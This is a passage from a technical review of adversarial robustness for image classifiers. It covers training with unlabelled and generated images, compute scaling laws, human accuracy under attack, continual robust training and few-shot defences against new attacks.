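It may seem odd that labels from an imperfect classifier are good enough for such a demanding task. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, explained this by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{ordinary error} + \Pr\big[\text{some allowed change alters the network's answer}\big]$$

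Only the first term depends on correct labels. The second depends on whether the network gives the same answer to a picture and to every allowed alteration of it, so a developer can measure and reduce it without knowing what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues' network lost 41.5 points of accuracy under the twenty-step attack, all on photographs it had classified correctly before they were altered. Correcting these errors mainly required training the network to keep its answers the same under allowed alterations of many different pictures.

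Uesato and colleagues tested this by hiding labels. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, the best existing methods reached a robust accuracy of 32.5% against a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 photographs raised it to 54.1% without their labels and 55.5% with them, so the pictures alone provided nearly all the benefit. Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test on SVHN, where the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4. Adding 531,000 pictures to a training set of 73,000 raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with machine-made labels and to 86.4% with the true ones.

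Even quite bad labels were useful. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, and it dropped by less than ten points when half were wrong. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to the errors that a real classifier makes, losing nearly 0.8 points of accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

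The same holds in the Gaussian model. In the example with 100 million features, one labelled point was enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner can therefore label another 116 points itself, almost certainly without a mistake, and averaging all 117 makes it as robust as if a person had labelled them. Both groups proved general versions of this result. The extra examples in the theorem are still necessary, but nearly all of them can be unlabelled.

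The content of the unlabelled pictures still matters. When Uesato and colleagues took their 32,000 unlabelled pictures from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.6%. That was 5.5 points lower than with CIFAR-10 photographs, but still far above the 32.5% without unlabelled pictures. Adding web pictures to the full CIFAR-10 training set helped only up to a point. Against a stronger attack called MultiTargeted, a 34-layer network reached 52.6% with 100,000 added pictures, 53.4% with 200,000 and 49.0% with 500,000. The researchers attributed the drop to pictures that didn't belong to any of the ten classes.

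Carmon and colleagues had gained from the same number of pictures from the same collection. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports an improvement of 1.83 points from increasing the number of pictures from 200,000 to 500,000. The difference probably comes from how each group chose its pictures. Uesato and colleagues considered only pictures from searches for the names of the ten classes, which gave them a smaller pool, and they ranked these with a classifier that had no "none of the above" class. Network size may also have contributed, since they found that their networks struggled to fit even the larger training sets. A 106-layer network with 200,000 added pictures reached 56.3% against the same strong attack.

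Altering the existing photographs is no substitute for adding new ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two standard methods, blanking out patches and applying a learned mixture of distortions. Both clearly improved ordinary accuracy but barely improved robust accuracy. A photograph of a frog with a patch blanked out still shows the same frog in the same place, and the network has already learned to resist attacks on it.

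### Generated images

The web has a limited supply of suitable photographs, and pictures further down the ranking are less likely to belong to one of the ten classes. From 2021, several groups turned to generative models, which learn from a set of pictures and then produce new ones like them. *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data*, by Gowal and colleagues, was among the first papers to take this approach. A generative model can produce as many pictures of frogs, for example, as training requires. The generated pictures count as clean examples because nobody has attacked them yet, and the training program must still find a harmful change to each one.

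In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated training pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. Without generated pictures, their networks were most robust around the 87th of 400 passes and then got worse, as Rice and colleagues would have predicted. With 20 million generated pictures, the network was most robust at the end of training, and early stopping made little difference. Short runs left the network undertrained, which was now a greater danger than training for too long. Their best network, with 70 layers and 267 million parameters, reached 70.69% robust accuracy, according to a later comparison in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Work of this period used up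 to 50 million generated pictures.

That figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses to test every entry. AutoAttack is harder than the tests in the earlier papers, and the choice of test can affect the score as much as the defence does. For example, one of Uesato and colleagues' networks scored 62.2% against a 20-step attack and 53.4% against MultiTargeted. The gain since 2019 is therefore probably larger than the published percentages suggest.

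It is puzzling that generated images help, since the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. In the Gaussian model they could not help, because a generator fitted to n examples would have the same errors in its estimate of θ as the classifier, and a million points drawn from it would only reproduce those errors. The improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the photographs contain more information about robustness than direct adversarial training could extract, and that training a generator is a better way to extract some of it. If so, the poor results of 2018 came from an inefficient method as well as a small dataset.

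### Scaling laws and compute

By 2023 developers could have as many training pictures as they liked, and the main limit was computing power. A typical step of adversarial training now used ten rounds of attack. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that such a step takes about as much computation as 27 runs of a picture through the network, compared with about three for an ordinary training step. Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation for the same network and number of pictures, and using more pictures or a larger network adds to the total.

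They wanted to know how best to divide a computing budget between network size and data, and how far a larger budget could go. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. Each network saw almost every picture only once. They also varied the quality of the pictures by using different generators and letting some of them take fewer steps to remove the noise. They then fitted a formula to the results:

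$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the network's loss on test photographs, a mixture of its loss with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones.

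With good pictures, it is best to increase network size and data at about the same rate. In one version of the formula, the best use of a budget 100 times larger is about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many pictures. With the worst pictures, a simpler fit gave about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many pictures, since more bad pictures add little.

By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher, with less than a third of the parameters. Another of their networks, trained without any real photographs, reached 71.7%.

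Their best result was 73.71%, a record in 2024, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The run used a 94-layer network and 500 million training pictures, counting repeats, of which 300 million were distinct. That is fifty times as many as the 10 million used in Mądry-style training for 200 passes over CIFAR-10.

| Work | Pictures added to CIFAR-10 | Network (layers, width) | Attack used for testing | Robust accuracy |
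|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, best version | none | 28, ×10 | 10-step | 56.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 from the web | 28, ×10 | tuned iterative attack | 62.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000 from the web | 106, ×8 | MultiTargeted | 56.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | up to 50 million generated | 70, ×16 | AutoAttack | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 94, ×16 | AutoAttack | 73.71% |

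Further gains seem likely to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Their record run used a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth of that. They concluded that researchers need better algorithms and architectures, because more computation alone will not solve the problem.

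The estimate of 90% is much less certain than the advice on how to divide a budget. New networks trained according to that advice beat the previous record, which confirmed it. But the plateau lies billions of times beyond the largest run used in the fit, and it exists partly because the formula includes the constant E. For one set of generated pictures, the formula puts the lowest possible loss at 0.56. A simpler curve without such a constant, fitted to runs on the same pictures, gives a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below that minimum. The existing runs are not enough to determine which is right.

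### Human accuracy under the same attack

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some of the attacked pictures had no right answer. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify them.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered photographs correctly, about 25 points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they would also have correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

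In some cases the attack had changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because at most one of the four people recognised the original class, and none did so with confidence. Most of these pictures no longer showed anything clearly. But in 39% of them the network and most of the people made the same mistake, and many of those seemed to show an object of the wrong class clearly. In a photograph 32 pixels square, changing each pixel value by 8 is apparently enough to make some animals look like others, at least when the attack targets a network that has learned to rely on the same features as people do.

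The image benchmark thus has a milder form of the problem with the text attacks, where replacing words could change a review's meaning. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated accuracy for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is closer to human performance than one would think from the usual score, but still far below it.

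The human score roughly agrees with the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. The human score comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and it rests on a generous assumption about the pictures they didn't see. The attack was also aimed at the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person, so the 90% doesn't measure human robustness in the same sense as the network's.

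### Retraining for a new attack

All this work concerns a single perturbation set, which every group knew before it began. A defender who meets a new attack and can describe it could reuse the 300 million generated pictures, because they are unattacked and can be used with any perturbation set. She would have to repeat the attack on each picture and the training that follows it. At the processor speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed for their 3,000-year estimate, their record run would take about four weeks on one processor, or less than seven hours on a hundred. Real runs are slower, but a well-equipped laboratory could probably retrain a CIFAR-10 classifier in days.

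Training on CIFAR-10 takes unusually little computation, though. Many image classifiers work on pictures 224 pixels square, which have 49 times as many pixels, and the computation needed to run a network of this type grows roughly in proportion. At that size, the same run would take almost four years on one processor, or about two weeks on a hundred. If a model takes a month to train in the ordinary way, adversarial training on the same number of examples would take about nine months on the same hardware.

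Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²² operations across more than 200 training runs, about ten times the computation of the record run alone, and much of it went into finding efficient settings. Some of those settings might not suit a new attack. The defender would also need a program that reliably finds harmful changes of the new kind, and searching for harmful rotations or stickers is different from searching for small pixel changes.

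The best of these networks still failed on about a quarter of attacked pictures, so an attacker who could choose among a few photographs would usually find one that worked. A defender who needs to respond quickly has good reason to keep her existing network and continue training it on the new attack, as long as it still resists the old one.

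## Continual robust training: updating an image classifier once the new attack is understood

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that researchers should design defences that can be updated quickly after release. Most research on adversarial training considers a single round, in which the defender releases a trained model, the attacker looks for inputs that fool it, and the defender loses if the error rate is higher than the task can tolerate. Dai and colleagues object that this leaves out what the defender should do next.

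Their argument starts from the number of possible attacks. Published attacks make small pixel changes, warp a picture, shift its colours, exploit JPEG compression or add artificial snow. People will invent more, and attempts to prepare for all of them in advance have gone badly. When some of the same researchers tested existing defences on a wide range of attacks, the best defence had a robust accuracy of 3.3% against the attack that worked best against it.

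Dai, Xiang and colleagues call their goal adversarial resilience. When a new attack appears, the current model must keep its error on earlier attacks below a set limit. It may do worse on the new attack, up to a second, looser limit. Within a fixed recovery time, an updated model must meet the stricter limit on both old and new attacks. Accuracy on unaltered inputs must stay high throughout.

Adapting to a new attack is hard if the defender has only the altered inputs that happen to arrive. She lacks the originals and the correct labels, attackers may plant inputs to corrupt her update, and known training methods need many examples. Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore proposed starting with a simpler problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the new perturbation set, meaning all the changes the attack can make to an image. She can then apply the attack to her own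 labelled training images to make as many examples as she needs.

That is realistic when a research group publishes an attack or a company's security team finds one. If a criminal finds it first, the definition requires only that the error stay below the looser limit until the defender learns how the attack works. The recovery time starts only then, so it excludes the time she spends detecting and understanding the attack.

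### Switching a robust network to another attack

Earlier evidence suggested that a short update could work. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) fine-tuned networks that resisted one kind of pixel change by training them briefly on another.

The experiments used three perturbation sets. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, here scaled from 0 to 1. The usual attack, called ℓ∞, may change every value by up to 8/255. An ℓ1 attack may make changes that total at most 12, so it could move twelve values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An ℓ2 attack is in between, with the squares of its changes adding up to at most 0.5².

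One of the networks Croce and Hein started from had 70 layers, and other researchers had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and web pictures. Its robust accuracy was 65.6% against ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% against ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein continued its training with ℓ1 attacks for three passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs, adding an equal number of web pictures. Accuracy against ℓ1 attacks rose to 70.2%, almost ten points above the previous record, which belonged to a much smaller network trained without extra pictures. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 90.7% to 92.4%. At the speed they reported for this network, three passes take a little over eight hours.

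On ImageNet, one pass raised a 50-layer network's accuracy under ℓ1 attack from 0% to 27.4%.

Gaining the new resistance lowered the 70-layer network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 65.6% to 33.9%. To preserve resistance to both attacks, Croce and Hein switched between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks from batch to batch, more often using the one the network was currently worse at resisting. After three passes of this training, the same network reached 58.3% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks and 54.3% against ℓ∞ attacks.

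It also reached 78.2% against ℓ2 attacks, although the fine-tuning included none. Croce and Hein had predicted this from the geometry of linear classifiers. A linear classifier that withstands two changes also withstands any mixture of them, and mixtures of the allowed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes include every ℓ2 change of size up to about 0.6. Neural networks are not linear, but the prediction held up well in their tests on CIFAR-10.

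### A penalty on changes in the scores

All three of these attacks limit the size of pixel changes, unlike attacks that warp the picture. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) extend fine-tuning to less similar attacks that arrive one after another. They first train a network against one known attack, then fine-tune it each time another appears, adding a penalty to the training loss in both stages.

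The penalty concerns the logits, the scores that a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a picture's ten scores define a point in a ten-dimensional space, and an attack moves that point. For a perturbation set S, the penalty is the average of the largest distance that any allowed change can move it:

$$r_S(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\delta\in S}\lVert h(x_i+\delta)-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

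Here h(x) is the list of scores for picture x, and m is the number of pictures. Training minimises the usual adversarial loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight λ. Finding the most disruptive change requires a second search for each picture, and Dai and colleagues cut that search to a single step to save time.

They chose this penalty because it bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. If L₁ is the larger loss and L₂ the smaller, then with high probability

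$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le M\big(r_{S_1}(h)+r_{S_2}(h)\big)+D$$

M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores, and D accounts for the error from estimating the averages on a finite sample. In the proof, each attack moves the scores at most a certain distance from those of the unaltered picture, so the scores of the two attacked versions differ by at most the sum of those distances. Multiplying that sum by M gives a limit on the difference in loss.

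During the first training, the defender can reduce the bound's term for the known attack, but the term for the unknown attack need not fall. The bound also compares two attacks on a single network. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it does not compare a network before and after an update, so it cannot guarantee that fine-tuning preserves resistance to earlier attacks.

The penalty helped a great deal against at least one unfamiliar attack. Dai and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, using only ℓ2 attacks, and tested it on StAdv, an attack that warps a picture by shifting its pixels slightly. Accuracy against StAdv was 2.1% without the penalty and 48.2% with it. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks stayed at about 70%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%.

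In a broader test with a weaker penalty, the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under every one of twelve attacks rose from 0.1% to only 5.9%. So the penalty provides a better starting point for an update, but the network still needs updating.

### Fine-tuning with replay

When a new attack arrives, the defender trains the network for ten more passes, adjusting it in smaller steps than before. For each batch of pictures, the program picks one attack from all those known so far, old or new. Dai and colleagues took the rule for choosing from Croce and Hein. If eₐ is the network's recent average error under attack a, the probability of picking that attack is

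$$p_a=\frac{e_a}{\sum_b e_b}$$

Suppose the network has recently failed on 30% of ℓ2-attacked pictures and 50% of warped ones. The program then uses ℓ2 attacks for about three batches in eight and warping for the other five. As the network learns to handle warping, the share of ℓ2 attacks rises.

Returning to old attacks in this way is called replay. The defender can always do it without storing attacked pictures, because she still has the programs that produce them. Since each batch uses only one attack, an update takes about as long with four known attacks as with two. Running every known attack on every picture and training on the most harmful result instead took 4.0 hours with two attacks and 8.5 hours with four.

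In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network first learned to resist ℓ2 attacks, then warping, ℓ∞ attacks and ReColor, which shifts a picture's colours. The second-to-last column of this table shows the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Colour shifts | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
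| First training, ℓ2 only | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| Update for warping | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| Update for ℓ∞ | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Update for colour shifts | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.3% | 65.9% | 47.8% | 35.0% | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
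| From scratch, worst attack per picture | 84.3% | 57.6% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 65.1% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Each update took about three hours. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues report that updating is more than three times as fast as retraining from scratch, which matches the comparison with the quicker of the two retraining methods. The slower method took eighteen times as long as the last update and gave the best result against all four attacks together.

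The first training and the three updates took 26.9 hours in total, about twice as long as a single retraining with the quick method. A defender who already knew all four attacks would save no time by training against them one by one. Updating helps when attacks are discovered over time, because the defender waits only a few hours after each discovery.

### How forgetting shows

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on the newest attack alone, without replay. One can follow the resistance to warping as the later attacks arrive:

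| Method | Warping, once learned | After the ℓ∞ update | After the colour update | All four attacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither replay nor penalty | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Penalty only | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Replay only | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Both | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |

Without replay or the penalty, the network had lost nearly all its resistance to warping after two more updates. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 80.9% to 90.4% over the same two updates, so a defender who tested only those pictures and the newest attack would have missed the loss.

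Some of the lost robustness could come from a real conflict between the attacks, which no training method would avoid. Training on both attacks from scratch helps separate this conflict from forgetting. In another experiment, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was fine-tuned on warping alone, and its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 51.4% to 31.1%. Training from scratch on the more harmful of the two attacks for each picture gave 45.0% against ℓ∞ attacks and nearly the same resistance to warping. About two thirds of the drop was therefore forgetting, which a better update could have prevented.

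The benefit of the penalty varies more than that of replay. When Dai and colleagues began the CIFAR-10 sequence with ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty added only one percentage point to the final accuracy against all four attacks. Fine-tuning without the penalty on the most harmful attack for each picture reached 41.5%, which was higher than the accuracy with the penalty and that of every network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, the penalty generally didn't help.

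They also tried a penalty that needs less computation and measures how far random noise moves the scores. It improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks when used in initial training, but generally made networks less robust when used in fine-tuning.

### What carries over from the first training

Three passes achieve a surprising amount, given how many the first training needs. As a control, Croce and Hein fine-tuned two copies of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for three passes. One copy already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, and the other had only had ordinary training. They then measured the share of pictures that each copy classified correctly under all of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

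The copy with adversarial training reached 41.2%, close to the 42.4% that the same method achieved in 80 passes from scratch, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The other copy reached 29.8% and lost 27.8 points of ordinary accuracy. Even after fifteen passes it reached only 40.0%. The ability to recognise the objects was evidently not enough, and most of the first adversarial training must go into learning something that also helps against other attacks.

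The most likely explanation is that the network reuses its features, the patterns it detects in a picture before it decides on a class. Adversarial training favours patterns that an attacker can't easily erase, such as the outline of a frog rather than a faint texture on its back. An update can keep most of these patterns and change how much the network relies on each. The defender in the Gaussian model did the same when she knew the class centres and set the weights of a hundred features to zero. But this explanation is inferred from accuracy scores, and there may be others.

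A network's initial accuracy against a new attack is a poor guide to whether an update will work. The ImageNet network went from 0% to 27.4% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks after its update, so its features must already have been useful even when it misclassified every attacked image.

Features learned against one attack help less against another the more the two attacks differ. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, before the network had trained on any ℓ∞ attacks, learning to resist warping cut its accuracy against them from 34.0% to 15.4%. Training on ℓ∞ attacks then raised that accuracy again and restored most of the lost resistance to ℓ2 attacks, which resemble ℓ∞ attacks more than warping does.

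On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, updating also fell well short of retraining. After the same sequence of four attacks, the updated network classified 42.6% of pictures correctly under every attack, compared with 55.3% for the best network trained from scratch. The last update took half an hour, and the full training took almost fifteen hours. A defender might release the quick update first and replace it when the full training finishes.

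Dai and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity between attacks could help defenders decide when an update is enough and when to retrain. They leave finding such a measure to future work.

### What the defender has to know

Like the first training, each update on CIFAR-10 used no observed attack examples. Instead, the program generated about half a million attacked pictures itself over ten passes. The defender doesn't need to learn from a few examples here because she already knows how the attack works.

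Even if she knows that someone is getting past her classifier with oddly warped pictures, she still needs a program that searches for harmful warps, and she must decide how much warping to allow. The tests used the same kinds of attack at the same strengths as the training, so the reported accuracies are for the case where she gets both right.

Dai and colleagues recognise this gap. They write that to recover from an attack that an adversary has invented and already used, a defender would need a monitoring system that can detect the attack and reproduce it for training. Until she has one, she must either work out the attacker's method from the few altered pictures she has caught or train on those pictures directly.

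## Few-shot defences for image classifiers: learning an attack from a handful of altered images

A typical image classifier has tens of millions of parameters, so it can memorise ten altered pictures without learning anything that helps it classify another. The ten pictures also show only ten of the changes that the attacker can make. Dai and colleagues avoided both problems by assuming that the defender can run the attack herself. If she has only the pictures, the missing information has to come from training she did before the attack.

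Several groups have built defences on this idea, each with a different kind of preparation, and report good results from ten or a hundred examples of a new attack. But most of their tests use pictures designed to fool the classifier before the update, and resisting attacks on the updated classifier is much harder.

### Practising on earlier attacks

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it can solve the next one from few examples. *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to detecting attacks, using a separate network to judge whether someone has tampered with a picture. Detectors then needed tens of thousands of attacked pictures, and new attacks appeared faster than anyone could collect that many. Ma and colleagues alternated between training two networks, one that learns to detect a particular attack and a master network that carries over what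 is useful from one attack to the next. On three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, they reported better detection from few examples than earlier methods.

A detector can block a picture, but it can't say what the picture shows. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MAD*, therefore used meta-learning to train the classifier itself, a method they call Meta-AT. They ran 30 published attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept some of them back for the final test. In each practice problem, the program takes a set S of pictures altered by five attacks and a set Q of other pictures altered by one of those five, with some unaltered pictures in both. It adjusts the network on S, measures the loss on Q, and then changes the starting parameters θ so that the same adjustment would have worked better:

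$$\theta'=\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta')$$

L_S and L_Q are the losses on the two sets, and β and λ are step sizes. After up to 5,000 such problems, the network should be able to learn an unfamiliar attack in a few steps.

In the final test, the network trained for about two minutes on one altered picture per class for each new attack. On CIFAR-10 it then classified about 69% of pictures from the new attacks correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 88.6%, compared with 94.8% for the undefended network. But plain adversarial training on the practice attacks alone reached about 59% on the new attacks, without any examples of them. Most of the resistance therefore came from training on the practice attacks, and meta-learning and the new examples together added about ten points.

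### A defender placed in front of the classifier

Companies can't always retrain a deployed model quickly. In *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it. If M is the classifier and D the new network, the system's answer to a picture x is M(x + D(x)), so D learns a correction that undoes the attack. The body of D is a model already trained for another purpose, such as the language model BERT. Training changes only the 36,864 values that rescale signals between its layers.

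In the main experiment, the defender trained on ten CIFAR-10 pictures from random classes, altered by PGD, the repeated-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. Training took 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and between 19 and 32 minutes in most of the other experiments. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 0% to 44.3%, but accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 93.8% to 68.8%. When the defender trained on one picture from each class instead, accuracy was 49.0% on attacked pictures and 77.3% on unaltered ones.

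It is unclear how much BERT's earlier training contributed. The same network with random starting values reached 42.4% on attacked pictures, only two points below the pretrained one, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 52.9%. When Wu and colleagues let every parameter of the random network change, accuracy on attacked pictures fell to 33.8%. Most of the resistance to the attack apparently came from limiting which parameters could change, while the earlier training mainly protected accuracy on unaltered pictures.

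### Continual Adversarial Defense

The most complete of these systems is Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD). Its developers required a defence against successive attacks to learn each new attack without forgetting earlier ones, need only a few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on both attacked and unaltered images.

CAD keeps the original classifier and adds a second, the defence model, for attacked images. The defence model first trains for 100 passes on plentiful examples of images altered by a known attack, PGD. It turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and compares them with stored prototypes, each representing the typical features of one class.

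Without a safeguard, this first training would spread the ten classes over the whole feature space, and the network might later place a frog altered by a new attack among the lorries. To address this, CAD uses a method from research on learning new kinds of object from few pictures. It places spare prototypes among the real ones and trains the network to keep the real classes compact, which leaves room around the spares. Blends of different pictures serve as substitutes for the categories that will be added later. Without this step, average accuracy after four attacks fell from 85.3% to 71.8%.

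When a new attack appears, the defender supplies up to ten labelled examples per class. CAD leaves the part of the network that computes features unchanged and trains the rest for four passes. To preserve what it learned about earlier attacks, it adds random noise to their prototypes and trains on the results as if they were features of pictures altered by those attacks. Storing the prototypes takes about 25 kilobytes per attack on CIFAR-10, roughly the size of ten lists of 640 numbers.

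Every picture goes through both classifiers, and a third, much smaller network decides how far to trust each:

$$\text{scores}(x)=w_1(x)\,f_{\text{original}}(x)+w_2(x)\,f_{\text{defence}}(x)$$

Here f is the class scores of each classifier, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the small network chooses for the picture x. CAD trains the small network only once, at the start, on pictures with distortions not specific to any attack. The network should learn to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones in general, and so never need an update.

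The developers tested CAD on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in a row. Some make small changes to every pixel, some make larger changes in a few places, and one changes a single pixel. After the first attack, CAD classified 94.5% of attacked images correctly. Its average over all attacks so far was 84.1% after the fourth and 78.2% after the ninth, when the best rival method averaged 74.6%. A version with unlimited examples and a separate defence model for each attack averaged 95.2% after the ninth, so the limits on data and memory lowered CAD's average by 17 points.

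In a shorter sequence, the developers varied the number of examples. The attacks were PGD, CW (an ℓ2 attack), EAD (an ℓ1 attack) and the one-pixel attack, in that order. For each stage, the table gives the average accuracy over all attacks up to that stage.

| New examples per class | After CW | After EAD | After one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.3% |
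| 5 | 89.4% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

One example per class did almost as well as fifteen. The averages understate the difference, because they include PGD, for which CAD had plenty of data. If accuracy on PGD stayed at 94.5%, accuracy on CW was about 81% with one example per class and 85% with ten. That gain is still small, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the preparation. Without a result for zero examples, the comparison can't confirm this.

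On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, CAD scored between 81.9% and 83.7% on each of nine attacks. It classified 88.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, only 1.7 points below the original classifier. At ten examples per class, it used a thousand attacked pictures for each new attack. A defender would rarely catch that many before the attack had done considerable harm, and real attackers may not target all classes equally.

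### Margins and replayed features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, keep a single classifier and prepare it differently. They start from the observation that attacked pictures usually lie close to the boundary between two classes. An ordinary picture's margin is the difference between the score of its correct class and the highest score of any other:

$$\text{margin}(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{y'\neq y}z_{y'}(x)$$

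According to Papernotes' summary, the method in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* searches for the smallest change that moves a picture to the classifier's decision boundary, then trains the network so that reaching the boundary takes a larger change. Pictures altered by a later attack should then be more likely to stay on the correct side.

The classifier is then trained on the attacks one at a time, normally with ten examples per class. Dai and colleagues could prevent forgetting by running old attacks again, but this defender never had the attack programs. Instead, the defender models the features of each class under each earlier attack as a mixture of several bell curves. Later updates use artificial features drawn from these mixtures. In the paper's supplementary materials, these are much closer to the features of real attacked pictures than those drawn from a single bell curve. An extra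 loss term keeps any one old attack from dominating the update.

The main experiments use ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so ten examples per class means 10,000 attacked pictures for each attack. In a harder test, the defender received between zero and ten examples from each of only ten randomly chosen classes. It therefore had at most a hundred pictures per attack, and none from the other 990 classes. The table gives the final accuracy on five attacks that all three experiments share.

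| Training sequence | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks, 10 examples in every class | 42.7% | 33.5% | 36.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Five attacks, 0–10 examples in 10 classes | 33.3% | 26.6% | 25.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 53.2% |
| Ten attacks, 10 examples in every class | 27.6% | 26.4% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 28.3% | 50.3% |

FGSM is a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The method beat all six rivals in each setting. In the test with at most a hundred pictures, the best rival, an earlier continual method called SSEAT, scored 24.2% against FGSM and 38.9% on unaltered pictures.

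Cutting the data at least a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Any resistance the classifier had in the 990 classes without examples must have come from its preparation or from the ten classes with examples. Doubling the number of attacks lowered FGSM accuracy and ordinary accuracy more than the shortage of pictures did. After ten attacks, the classifier misclassified about half of the unaltered photographs, an error rate few companies would accept.

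Some of the figures are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, with ten examples per class, the method scored 70.8% under AutoAttack, within three points of the 2024 record that Bartoldson and colleagues set using 300 million generated images. Even plain adversarial training scored 60.4% in the same comparison, whereas Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from it with the full dataset and an easier test.

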